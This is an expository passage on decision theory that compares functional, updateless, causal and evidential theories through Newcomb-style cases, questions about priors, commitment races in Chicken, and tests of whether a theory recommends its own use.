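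In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and FDT recommends refusing because people who would refuse rarely hear from her. Schwarz considers that rarity irrelevant because the victim already faces a blackmailer. The example requires her to be very accurate. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million and she approaches everyone who would pay, refusing is the better policy only if she approaches fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

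In another of his cases, it is harder to defend FDT by pointing out that most of its followers do well. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. Everyone who follows FDT in this case has a miserable life, whereas almost everyone with a policy of taking Left keeps $100 and lives happily. A man who followed CDT but had the same father would do better.

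In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski argued that taking Left in the bomb case is optimal by the same probabilities that define the problem. Demski thinks the other outcomes should count because the predictor's error rate makes sense only if things could have gone otherwise. Of a trillion trillion agents with a policy of taking Left, about one burns. The agent in front of the bomb can accept this figure and still object that it knows it is the one that burns.

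### What the prediction depends on

An FDT agent takes Left because it supposes that the predictor's forecast changes with its decision. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the theory on this basis. If someone predicts that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, the prediction and the display both depend on the addition function. Similarly, an agent's choice and an accurate prediction of it both depend on the agent's decision procedure.

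MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a machine computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if people in that country use it to mark positive numbers, and nothing inside the calculator determines what the sign means.

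A predictor can also succeed without modelling the agent's decision function. If Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, the predictor can beat chance by asking people where they come from. Under FDT, this would probably count as a mere correlation, so the theory would recommend taking both boxes, although the usual case for one-boxing does not depend on how the predictor works. MacAskill adds that one could change the predictor's method in small steps from using a mere correlation to running a simulation, and that FDT's recommendation would change abruptly at one of those steps.

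These objections apply to FDT's counterfactuals, not to choosing policies by a prior. An updateless agent that reads "given" evidentially needs only a correlation between its policy and the prediction, so it would still take Left.

### Caring about oneself in particular

The description of the bomb case doesn't say what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that this matters. If the simulation saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor then forecasts Left, and in the rare case where she is wrong, the agent pays $100 and lives. So in that case, an updateless agent that sees a bomb takes Right.

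If the simulation also saw a bomb, an agent who sees a bomb cannot tell whether it is the simulation. If it cares only about what happens to itself, it should take Right, because a simulation ends whatever it chooses, while a real person who takes Left burns. An updateless agent cannot reason this way, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and cannot represent which person in them is "me". In effect, an updateless agent has to care about its copies as much as about itself.

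A second commenter replied that even a selfish agent would commit to taking Left before opening its eyes. The first answered that the agent had not done so, and that given its values it should now take Right.

Values that refer to "me" do not stay consistent when an agent reflects on them, and Wei Dai, UDT's originator, later listed this among the problems that remain open. UDT avoids it only by assuming that the agent has no such values. Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track. He suggested that its supporters should have presented it as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, rather than as an advance on CDT and EDT.

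### Do the theories rank different things?

The two sides may not disagree. In MacAskill's view, CDT and EDT say which acts are right, while FDT seems to say which procedure an agent should have, so FDT is "not playing the same game". He suggests applying one theory to acts, dispositions and rules alike. Global CDT, for instance, holds that the right one of each is whichever would bring about the most expected utility. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma can then be right even though the best sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Cooperating is then a bad act that comes from a good disposition, which is how Parfit saw the driver's decision to pay.

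MacAskill adds that the best procedure depends on the world. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, one would want to follow any other procedure. For a real person, the best procedure is a collection of rough rules that resembles none of the theories.

Schwarz also separates the design of successful agents from the theory of rational choice, and notes that a designer could change an agent's values instead of its decision theory. Suppose twins who both confess get five years each, and twins who both stay silent get one. If only one confesses, that twin goes free and the other gets ten. Now suppose a twin counts both sentences equally. If the other stays silent, the total is two years for staying silent and ten for confessing. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Staying silent is never worse, so a causal theorist with these values can recommend it. Likewise,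 a vengeful person who would rather expose a blackmailer than pay will receive few threats.

The division of labour does not cover every case. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) objects that global CDT cannot recommend paying in counterfactual mugging if the agent first considers the question after tails, because by then no disposition it could evaluate would bring it the $10,000. The essay proposes that updateless choice is a theory of commitment, separate from the theory of rational acts. On this view, an agent should commit now to doing, in every later situation, whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. The agent then takes Left without having to believe that doing so is rational or that it can change the past.

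This is easier to accept than the claim that burning to death is the rational act, but it depends on whether people can make such a commitment. The essay compares the commitment to resolving to get up early and admits that it might fail in front of a bomb. A commitment that can't be broken leaves the agent no decision to make. If the agent can still take Right, it needs a reason not to, which was Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice.

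Demski rejects the peace settlement. Demski calls the usual triple of beliefs, values and available acts a decision point, and defines a decision problem as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world, perhaps with some element of chance. The function may consult the procedure at several decision points, including hypothetical ones. One version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes works like this:

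1. Find out what the procedure would do on seeing a full first box.
2. If it would take only that box, put $1,000,000 there. Otherwise, leave it empty.
3. Show the procedure the boxes and carry out its choice.

CDT and UDT both supply procedures, so they compete in the same problem, and the procedure that takes one box does better.

The definition also shows that a given procedure can face some problems only if it is misinformed. Suppose half the population has a gene that causes cancer and also a tendency to smoke. Smoking is harmless and enjoyable. If 80% of people with the gene smoke and 20% of the others do, a smoker has an 80% chance of having the gene. Critics of EDT use this case because EDT seems to advise against smoking. But if everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke, and a smoker's chance of having the gene would be 50%. A CDT agent who believes the 80% figure applies to it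 is therefore wrong about its situation. Demski thinks it is unfair to judge a procedure by what it does with false information, and counts it in a procedure's favour if a troublesome case cannot arise for it.

David Lewis had already resisted this kind of restriction. He granted that a fully rational agent who knows itself well may never face a Newcomb problem, but held that decision theory should also advise people with less self-knowledge. Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build an agent with that flaw.

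The result also depends on what counts as accurate information. One standard requires the agent's probabilities to match the true frequencies given what it observes, but lets a predictor consult the procedure about an observation that never occurs. The three steps above meet this standard, and UDT does best under it. A stricter standard requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate wherever anyone consults the agent, even inside a prediction. An agent that seems to see a full box must then allow that it may exist only inside a prediction, and it can make good choices by updating in the ordinary way. Demski prefers the first standard because it seems to cover more problems, but is open to the two being equivalent.

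Demski's definition shows that the theories can conflict, because both can guide the same agent through the same series of events. It does not show that an agent should care about its average result over all those events. A designer who must choose one procedure before the prediction has good reason to use the average, but on the time-slice view, that is not a reason for the agent looking at the bomb. Demski answers that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice should not make them work against one another. Demski still allows that some agents may care only about the world they are actually in, and that such an agent could reasonably refuse to pay Omega.

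### Which prior?

An agent can apply CDT or EDT using only its present beliefs. UDT also needs a prior, which Demski considers a real disadvantage. Agents who conditionalise start from a prior too, but they tend to come to agree as evidence accumulates. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Cole Wyeth points out that this doesn't help with updateless choice, because evidence never corrects the probabilities used to choose the policy.

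Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives two examples of how long the effect can last. In the first, Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 a week to an agent who would have kept paying after tails, so an updateless agent pays forever. In the second, the agent's prior includes a Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to refuse such requests.

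If the lizards would pay $1 million a week, two agents who differ only in their prior probability for Lizard World follow opposite policies.

| Prior probability of Lizard World | Weekly value of always paying Omega | Weekly value of always refusing | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4,945 | $1,000 | Pay forever |
| 1% | About $4,900 | $10,000 | Refuse forever |

Both agents live on Earth, and both may be certain by now that they will never meet a lizard. They still act differently every week, and no further evidence will change that. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior will contain many hypotheses like this one.

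It is also unclear how much mathematics the prior should include. Omega could use the parity of a digit of π instead of a coin. When Omega asks for payment, an agent whose prior includes the digit refuses, while an agent whose prior leaves the digit open pays for the sake of a world that could not have existed. Paying may seem tolerable for the trillionth digit, which nobody can work out in their head, but it seems much less so for the first decimal digit, which is 1. An agent that fixed its prior before learning any arithmetic would treat the two digits alike.

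Wyeth reports that updateless theorists disagree about how early the prior should be. Some would place it before the agent existed, in case someone examined the agent's code when deciding whether to create it. The agent would then choose its policies as if it knew nothing about the universe except perhaps what pure reason could establish. Wyeth says he would not build a robot this way.

The usual defence is that an agent must trust its own prior, which is its best description of the world. Demski replies that people often trust beliefs they do not yet have. Alice may expect Bob's probabilities, or her own next year, to be better than her current ones without knowing what they will be. Demski also imagines a machine built to make updateless choices on humanity's behalf. Its designers have two candidates for the prior that people really have, and only the machine will be able to find out which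 is right. They would want it to find out and use that one, rather than weigh the two equally forever. Demski thinks people are in a similar position with their own priors.

### Learning without losing coordination

Updateless agents can still act on what they learn. MacAskill worries that someone whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches would have to go on choosing avocado even after discovering a preference for hummus. Demski answers that the policy "take whichever I turn out to like" is better than "always take avocado" even when judged by the prior. If the prior probability of preferring avocado was 0.7, the first policy gives the person the preferred sandwich every time and the second only 70% of the time.

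The difficulty comes when using a piece of information would help in some situations and hurt in others, which Soto (2024) describes as a trade-off in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. An agent that learns a digit of π and lets it guide all its choices will do better at problems that call for the digit. But it will no longer act for the sake of the world in which the digit is different, so it loses the benefits of coordinating with the version of itself in that world.

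Soto argues that if the agent learns everything first and then decides what to use, it faces the same problem in making that decision. If the decision depends on all the information, the agent has already given up coordination. Otherwise, the agent is being updateless and must rely on its prior to judge which information is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the post, objected that an updateless agent never needs to fear information because it reacts as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self may have wanted the wrong thing.

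Another commenter proposed that agents update on the results of their own calculations but not on their observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it can still pay when Omega tosses an ordinary coin. Soto doubts that the two kinds of information can always be separated, and adds that agents who do not follow the rule might exploit those who do.

Demski considers updating on everything, but slowly. In week t, the agent follows the policy that is best by the probabilities it had after f(t) weeks of evidence, where f(t) lags behind t but grows without limit. For example, f(t) could be a tenth of t, rounded down. If Omega keeps asking for payment over a coin it tossed in week 1, the agent pays for nine weeks and stops in week 10, when it starts to use what it learned in week 1. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent goes on paying, because the probabilities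 it uses never reflect the latest toss. The agent also eventually stops obeying imaginary lizards.

But this agent is dynamically inconsistent again, because in week 10 it abandons the policy of paying forever, which was best by its original prior. Someone who trusts the prior will say that the agent is ignoring a good reason to pay. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior is not necessarily a good one. An alternative is to keep UDT and choose a prior in which what happens in one possible world doesn't depend forever on what the agent does in another. That would allow learning, but it would require explaining why the world should be like that.

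In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin start from a different limitation, that an agent may fail to think of a possibility at all. They use the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the other player swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other dares, and −10 if both dare. The other player moves first but can predict her policy perfectly, and an ordinary opponent will swerve if her policy is to dare no matter what. Alice therefore adopts that policy. Then she sees her opponent dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents are crazy and dare regardless of her policy.

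A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and dares as planned. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of all the possibilities it knows of now, and follows the best policy under that prior. Suppose Alice should have given a crazy opponent a probability of c. Always daring was then worth −10c and being ready to swerve was worth −1, so she should now swerve if c is more than 1/10. She reaches this conclusion without conditionalising on what her opponent did, although doing so would have made a crazy opponent even more likely.

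An ordinary opponent can exploit this by daring if he foresees that it will make Alice think of crazy opponents and swerve. She then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent cannot both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer to follow the policy. In a discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, they deny that Alice gives up expected value when she revokes her commitment, because she does what was best by the prior she now thinks she should have had.

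One of them, commenting on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, says that an agent may also revise its prior after reflecting on how to set priors. This could help with the lizards, since an agent might decide that it should never have taken them seriously. But the proposal needs a clear distinction between finding that a prior was unreasonable and finding that it was wrong about the facts. An agent that could conclude, after seeing tails, that it should have expected tails would in effect be conditionalising, and would refuse to pay Omega.

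Wyeth prefers an evidential agent that uses everything it now knows to choose policies for the future. It would take one box in any Newcomb problem it had anticipated, which he thinks is all one can reasonably ask. It would not pay Omega if it first heard of the game after the coin toss.

### What is left of the case for expected utility?

UDT normally scores policies by expected utility. One of the main arguments for doing so is that it keeps an agent's later rankings consistent with its earlier ones, but updateless choice weakens this argument because an updateless agent ranks its policies only once. In Raiffa's tree, an updateless agent with the Allais preferences takes the safe option and has no reason to pay to have the gamble removed. It also has no reason to avoid free information, since it can choose a policy that ignores the information.

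Hammond's argument fails against updateless choice as it does against resolute choice, because updateless agents also violate his consistency premise. A defender of UDT who wants expected utility has to argue directly that choices between whole policies must satisfy Independence.

Choosing one policy for a whole life narrows the practical difference between risk-averse agents and expected-utility maximisers. The risk-averse agent who squares the probabilities of gains prefers 1 unit for certain to a single coin toss for 3 units or nothing. But if it expects 100 such offers with independent tosses, accepting them all scores about 141 by the same formula, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. Refusing them all scores 100. The agent therefore accepts every toss, as an expected-utility maximiser would. The difference remains for a single very large gamble like Allais's, because nothing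 else in the agent's life is big enough to balance the risk.

### Racing to commit

Two updateless agents can also harm each other by committing early. In Chicken, the first player to visibly throw away the steering wheel wins. With Alice's payoffs, suppose that each player can either commit to daring immediately or wait and respond to what the other does, and that waiting is worth −1 because the other player will dare. If a player's prior gives probability q to the other backing down, committing is worth −10(1 − q), which is better than waiting if q is more than 0.9. If both players' priors put q above 0.9, both commit and each gets −10, although each did what was best by its own prior.

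Learning more about the other player might have prevented the crash, but each player has a reason to avoid learning it. As Soto explains, if a player would swerve on learning that its opponent will dare, the opponent has a reason to dare. A player can get the same information by thinking about its opponent as by watching it. Each player may therefore want to commit before it has thought much, which is when its prior is worst.

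A commenter objected that an updateless agent cannot race, because calculating its decision only reveals what it was always going to decide. Soto answered that neither agent knows the result in advance. While they are uncertain about each other's calculations, one agent can believe that settling on a strategy early will influence what the other concludes.

Another commenter suggested a policy for dealing with bullies. The agent first tries to agree with the other player on a fair coin toss to decide who swerves, which gives each an average of −0.5. If the other player has committed to daring instead, the agent dares back with probability x. The bully then averages −10x, which is worse than the coin toss if x is more than 0.05. At x = 0.05, the agent averages −1.45, compared with −1 if it always swerved. An updateless agent can accept this extra loss, though an agent that decides afresh would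 not, and a bully who foresees this response has no reason to commit.

Soto thinks that policies like this may work well in practice but cannot work for every prior. The other player may have a different idea of what is fair and a policy of punishing anyone who resists it. Greater intelligence does not clearly help, because when both players are smarter, each is also harder to predict. Soto compares the task to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which does not get easier as one's play improves. Soto agrees with another commenter that the obstacle may lie in game theory, not in updatelessness. In a game of Chicken, an agent that conditionalises also has a reason to throw away its steering wheel if it can do so before its opponent does.

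## Must a sound decision theory recommend its own use?

A driver who throws away the steering wheel decides now how to act later. An agent could do this for all its later problems by choosing a decision theory. That is also a choice, so each theory can be applied to it. Meacham reports that Brian Skyrms raised the question of whether a theory recommends its own use in 1982, and noted that it may recommend a rival for some series of problems.

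### How the test works

Pettigrew and colleagues treat the options in this choice as picking strategies, which specify what option to take in every problem the agent might face. The agent gives each possible problem a probability, and a strategy's utility is the utility of the option it picks in the problem that arises. Choosing a strategy is like leaving instructions for a stockbroker without knowing what will be for sale. A theory recommends itself if it permits the agent to choose a strategy that picks as the theory does.

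A money pump shows that a theory does badly in one series of offers, but the theory might make up for this in other situations. Weighing the good results against the bad requires a decision theory, and the test uses the theory under examination because using a different one would beg the question against it.

Pettigrew (2025) shows in *Lecture 4* that this weighing can favour an exploitable agent. Each of the earlier tennis bets costs £1 and pays £3, and the player now has an even chance of winning. The agent uses Buchak's risk-weighted theory with r(p) = p³, so a single bet scores −1 + 0.5³ × 3 = −0.625 and the agent refuses it. The agent is equally likely to face sequence A, with one bet on the player winning and one on her losing, or sequence B, with two bets on her winning.

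| Strategy | Result in A | Result in B | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every bet | £0 | £0 | 0 |
| Accept every bet | £1 | £4 or −£2 | −0.69 |
| Accept only bets on her winning | £2 or −£1 | £4 or −£2 | −1.17 |
| Accept only bets on her losing | £2 or −£1 | £0 | −0.55 |

In sequence A, the agent misses a certain gain of £1 by refusing both bets. But accepting every bet could lose it £2 in sequence B. By the standard of an agent this cautious, missing the £1 is better than risking that loss. It would do better still by accepting both bets in A and refusing both in B, which scores 0.125. Pettigrew excludes that strategy because a bet on the player winning is the same decision problem in both sequences, and a picking strategy has to treat it the same way each time.

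### Which theories pass

Expected utility theory passes whenever the states of the world are independent of what the agent chooses. If s(D) is the option that strategy s picks in problem D, then

EU(s) = Σ P(D) × EU(s(D)), summing over problems D.

Each problem contributes a separate term, so a strategy that picks the best option in every problem has the highest total, and any strategy with a positive probability of picking something worse has a lower one. Expected utility theory therefore recommends only strategies that are certain to agree with it. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that this still holds when the problem an agent faces is evidence about the world, provided the agent conditionalises on that evidence.

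Another example from Pettigrew shows how a risk-averse agent fails. The agent can buy a bet that pays £10 if the player wins, at a price equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £10. Suppose the agent thinks the player has a 1/2 probability of winning. The table gives the value of each strategy before the agent learns the price, using r(p) = p² for the risk-weighted scores.

| Buys at any price below | Expected utility | Risk-weighted score |
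|---|---|---|
| £0 (never buys) | 0 | 0 |
| £1.25 | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| £2.50 | 0.94 | −0.17 |
| £5.00 | 1.25 | −0.73 |
| £7.50 | 0.94 | −1.76 |

An expected-utility maximiser who knows the price buys below £5, which is also its best strategy before it learns the price. The risk-averse agent buys below £2.50, since 0.5² × 10 = 2.5. At a price of £1, for example, buying scores 1.50. But before it learns the price, the agent scores its own strategy at −0.17 and would prefer to leave the decision to someone more cautious, such as an agent with r(p) = p³, who buys only below £1.25. This is because buying below £2.50 gives a 1/8 chance of winning a bet and a 1/8 chance of losing one, and the risk-weighted formula gives a 1/8 chance of the best results a weight of 1/64 but a 1/8 chance of the worst a weight of 15/64.

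The same agent would prefer a bolder decision-maker if it expected to face different choices. In an earlier draft, Pettigrew considers choices between two options with random utilities. In that case, an agent with r(p) = p² and a credence of 0.3 in one of two states prefers exponents between about 1.2 and 2 to its own exponent of 2.

Any theory that permits the Allais preferences and has a definite preference in the last choice of Raiffa's tree fails to recommend its own use under some expectations about what the agent will face. The earlier agent, with an 11% chance of facing that choice and 1 for certain otherwise, would tell its broker to play safe but would gamble if it chose for itself. If a different agent would play safe at that choice, we can replace the certain 1 with nothing, and the Allais preferences then lead that agent to tell its broker to gamble. Pettigrew and colleagues show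 how to turn any violation of Independence into such a case.

For agents with a range of probabilities instead of a single one, the result depends on the rule they use. Γ-Maximin, the cautious rule from the second urn, can forbid every strategy that agrees with it. Two more permissive rules, E-Admissibility and Maximality, never do. E-Admissibility permits an option if it is best according to at least one probability in the agent's range. Maximality forbids an option only if a single alternative is better according to every probability in the range.

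These rules still forbid some combinations of choices that they permit separately. Suppose the agent's probability that the player will win ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and it will be offered one of the two £1 tennis bets, each equally likely. It may refuse either bet, since each loses money on average by some probability in the range. But it may not adopt the strategy of refusing both. If p is the probability that she wins, accepting whichever bet comes up is worth

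0.5 × (3p − 1) + 0.5 × (3(1 − p) − 1) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Tossing a coin to decide whether to accept is worth only 0.25, so the rules forbid that too. The agent has to plan as if it had picked one probability from its range and would use it in every problem. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how this differs from expected utility theory with some freedom over which probability to adopt. The agent in this example makes only one bet, so a time-slice theorist cannot attribute the fault to a series of selves.

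### What causal decision theory would adopt instead

The theorem does not cover Newcomb's problem, where the agent's way of choosing affects what is in the box. Suppose a causal decision theorist will face the problem next month, and the predictor will examine the agent's decision theory next week. A theory the agent adopts today can then influence the prediction, but it could not if the predictor had made the prediction last week. Let p again be the agent's credence that the million is already in the box.

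| Theory adopted today | Prediction next week | Prediction last week |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| Always take one box | $990,000 | $1,000,000p |
| Take one box only if the prediction comes after today | $990,000 | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |

By causal reasoning, the mixed theory in the last row is at least as good as the others in both cases. Critics of CDT call it "son of CDT". It responds to predictions that its adoption can influence and ignores all earlier ones. An agent who adopts it today will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy made tomorrow, because the adoption affects how both players choose, but will defect against a copy made yesterday. If that earlier copy reasons the same way, it will defect too, and both will do worse than if they had cooperated.

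The mixed theory's dependence on the adoption date can look arbitrary. If one person adopts the theory at 20 and another at 30, they will respond differently to a predictor who studied them both at 25, even if she was equally accurate about both. A causal theorist can answer that the date matters because adopting the theory cannot influence what happened earlier. That explains why CDT recommends the mixed theory, but it does not make the mixed theory a better account of rational choice than CDT.

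CDT's defenders can also deny that the recommendation shows that CDT is wrong. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that an agent should commit to one-boxing before the prediction if it can. In his view, this commitment turns the later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. That description fits an agent with a fixed instruction to take one box, but it fits the mixed theory less well, because an agent using that theory still has to find out when the prediction took place and work out what to do.

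CDT can also fail the test without a predictor. Meacham limits the test to agents who expect to conditionalise, keep the same values and follow their theory. Without these limits, a theory could fail through no flaw of its own. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads but expects to forget may prefer a rule of always betting on heads to any theory that would use her later beliefs. Even with the limits, CDT fails in Satan's Apple, where taking only the first 100 pieces is much better than following CDT. EDT fails when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, because it ranks a theory that always takes one box above itself.

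### Can a correct theory forbid its own use?

Pettigrew and colleagues argue that it cannot:

1. Suppose a theory is correct, so that it forbids exactly the options that are irrational.
2. The theory forbids its own use.
3. It is therefore irrational to use the theory.
4. But it cannot be irrational to use the correct theory of rational choice.

The suppositions therefore contradict each other, so no theory that forbids its own use is correct. The argument does not cover theories that are too difficult or demanding to use, since the test assumes that the agent can apply each theory perfectly and without effort.

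Step 4 is still too strong. A demon could fine people $1,000 for using the correct theory, whatever they choose. If the theory recommends avoiding pointless fines, it recommends using another theory. This does not make its verdicts about other choices wrong. The demon could target any theory, so a test that included such cases would eliminate every theory on which the fine matters.

Pettigrew and colleagues allow for this by limiting their claim to cases where choosing a strategy has no causal or evidential effect on which problems arise or what the options are worth. The Allais agent fails even in these cases. CDT fails in Newcomb's problem, but the claim does not cover that case, so this argument does not refute CDT.

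| What responds to the agent's theory | Example | Does step 4 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, except which option the agent picks | Instructions for the broker | Yes |
| A prediction of which option the agent will pick | Newcomb's problem | Not under the limited claim |
| A penalty for using the theory, whatever the agent picks | The demon | No |

A defender of the Allais preferences could also reply that risk-weighted theory applies only to ordinary choices, not to choices between strategies. But an agent choosing a strategy for its broker faces the same probabilities and payoffs as in Allais's original choice, so the defender must explain why the theory applies to one choice and not the other. The defender could instead let the agent's credences change when it learns which problem it faces, even though learning this gives it no evidence about the outcome. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge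 that this restores agreement but consider it a major concession.

Pettigrew and colleagues tested the most promising reply, which is that the troublesome expectations are rare. An 11% chance of facing one particular choice is an odd thing to expect, and an agent that is certain which problem it will face always approves of its own choice. They therefore tried many broader distributions of two-option problems, with a range of credences and risk functions. In every case, the agent preferred a strategy that its own theory would not follow, though they have no general proof. Resolute and updateless agents can answer the objection by following whichever strategy scored best in advance, so it is strongest against an agent that both weights risk and makes each decision afresh.

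### "Why ain'cha rich?"

An older argument is that decision theories should be judged by how well their followers do. Defenders and critics of causal decision theory both expect people who take one box in Newcomb's problem to leave with about a million dollars and people who take both to leave with about a thousand. On this argument, the difference counts against causal decision theory, which recommends taking both.

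Gibbard and Harper answered that if someone predicts irrational behaviour and rewards it, irrational people will be rich. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that a causal theorist's views are consistent. An evidential theorist will say that an act that reliably comes with a reward is the rational act. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, adds that the predictor rewards people whom she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, and not irrationality as such. Gaifman's Mr. Z., by contrast, offered a bonus for irrationality.

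A better reply for causal theorists is that followers of EDT do not consistently end up richer. With transparent boxes, followers of both theories usually get only $1,000. In the baseball example, where a perfect predictor announces whether each bet will win, a follower of CDT can expect to be $7 ahead after ten games and a follower of EDT $7 behind.

An evidential theorist could avoid both losses by binding herself before she saw the boxes or heard the predictions. A causal theorist could not escape poverty this way if the predictor made the forecast before she was born. So under the Binding Principle, which excuses losses that agents able to bind themselves would avoid, the argument from wealth would favour EDT again. Meacham rejects that principle and concludes that the argument favours neither theory. One can ignore wealth when judging theories, or look for a theory that does well in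 all of these cases.

### What counts as success?

Greene takes the second course and defends "success-first" theories, which he says include the proposals of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham. He compares decision theorists to scientists testing a drug, who change the treatment, hold other factors fixed and see what happens. The experiments in decision theory are imaginary, with agents who have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and the results depend on what the experimenter varies.

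| What varies | What stays fixed | Best choice, opaque box | Best choice, both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act does not cause | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The act | Only what the act is not evidence about | One box | Both boxes |
| The agent's decision theory | Everything the theory does not cause | One box | One box |

Greene favours varying the theory. He thinks that if two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd for the more rational one to do worse. He can still reject some of EDT's recommendations. When a gene causes both smoking and cancer, adopting a different theory does not change who has the gene, so a theory that permits harmless smoking does better. He excludes the demon's fine, just as a researcher would not call a flu treatment ineffective because someone poisoned the patients who received it.

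Existing success-first theories also fall short by this standard. A resolute agent who first hears of Newcomb's problem after the prediction has not resolved to one-box. Meacham's cohesive theory, read causally, ranks strategies by credences that may not reflect knowledge of today's date. If those credences give the agent less than about a 0.001 chance of existing before the prediction, two-boxing scores higher, because the chance of influencing whether the million is in the box is worth less than the extra $1,000.

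But success is not a neutral standard for comparing the theories. Pettigrew and colleagues point out that assessing a decision theory as a means to someone's ends already requires an account of which means are rational. Greene's experiments illustrate the problem, although he presents them in defence of the success-first approach. The first row of the table gives CDT's verdicts and the second gives EDT's. A causal theorist can accept every result in the third row and still say that the results address a different question, because an agent standing in front of the boxes is choosing an act rather than a theory.

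The experiment also needs a starting point. Greene starts it when the agent can first adopt a theory, so a prediction made before the agent's birth stays fixed. He says that varying such a prediction would test whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality. A supporter of functional decision theory would let the prediction vary, because it depends on the same decision function as the agent's choice. The two would agree on how much money everyone receives but disagree about which theory succeeds.

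Greene's measure also relies on expected utility, because it ranks theories by average payoff. A risk-averse agent might prefer a theory with a lower average and fewer disasters. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment, so someone also has to decide how much each problem counts. The self-recommendation test judges each theory by its own measure instead of a common one, so it cannot decide between theories that pass. Maximin and expected utility theory both recommend themselves but differ on whether to take the tennis bets.
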